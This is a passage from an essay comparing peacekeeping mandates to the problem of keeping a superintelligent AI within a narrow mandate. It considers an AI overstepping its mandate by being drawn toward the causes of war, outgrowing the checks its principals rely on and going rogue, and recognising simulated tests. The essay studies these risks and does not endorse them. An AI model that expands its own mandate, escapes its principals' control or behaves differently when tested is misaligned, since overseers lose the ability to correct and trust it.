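In some ways an AI would be easier to keep within a narrow mandate than the UN or a government. It has no career to advance, and it would not need a larger mission to justify more posts for its colleagues. It also has no national interest. South Africa wanted a friendly territory on its border, and France, Britain and the United States wanted Gaddafi gone before they had a mandate to protect civilians from him. An AI would have no such motive unless its training had produced one or a developer had hidden one in it.

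Developers can also test an AI in ways that nobody can test a peacekeeping force. They can simulate the same crisis thousands of times, change one clause of the mandate and compare the results, which would partly solve the problem of drawing conclusions from 15 cases. They can also partly inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it when it fails.

But most of the ways mandates grew did not depend on ambition. Preventing war would still lead an AI towards the causes of war, and an AI able to address those causes might be drawn to them more strongly than a UN mission with no money. Governments could still add tasks, and might add even more than the Security Council does, because a capable AI could take on a new one with almost no extra resources. People would also come to depend on an AI that protected them well, and might be afraid to retire it.

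The analogy is weakest where a superintelligent AI would be much stronger than its principals. Every intervener in these cases depended on others. UNOSOM II needed soldiers, the High Representative needed NATO, and the Board of Peace needed Israel's permission to enter Gaza. Even South Africa, which defied the UN for decades, eventually left Namibia because of the cost of the war and pressure from abroad. A superintelligent AI that could build its own machines and earn its own money might not need troops, funds or consent, so the checks that worked best in the past could stop working even if nobody changed the mandate.

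The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between making an AI safe by limiting its options and doing so by shaping its motivations. Peace operations have relied heavily on limiting options, and their principals usually did not have to ask what an intervener would do if nobody could stop it. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) addresses that question for situations in which an AI could go rogue and succeed. Carlsmith would start by ensuring that an AI follows instructions where disobedience is not dangerous, and later steps would have to extend that good behaviour to situations where it is. Developers cannot safely test a superintelligent AI in a real situation of this kind, and it might recognise a simulated one.
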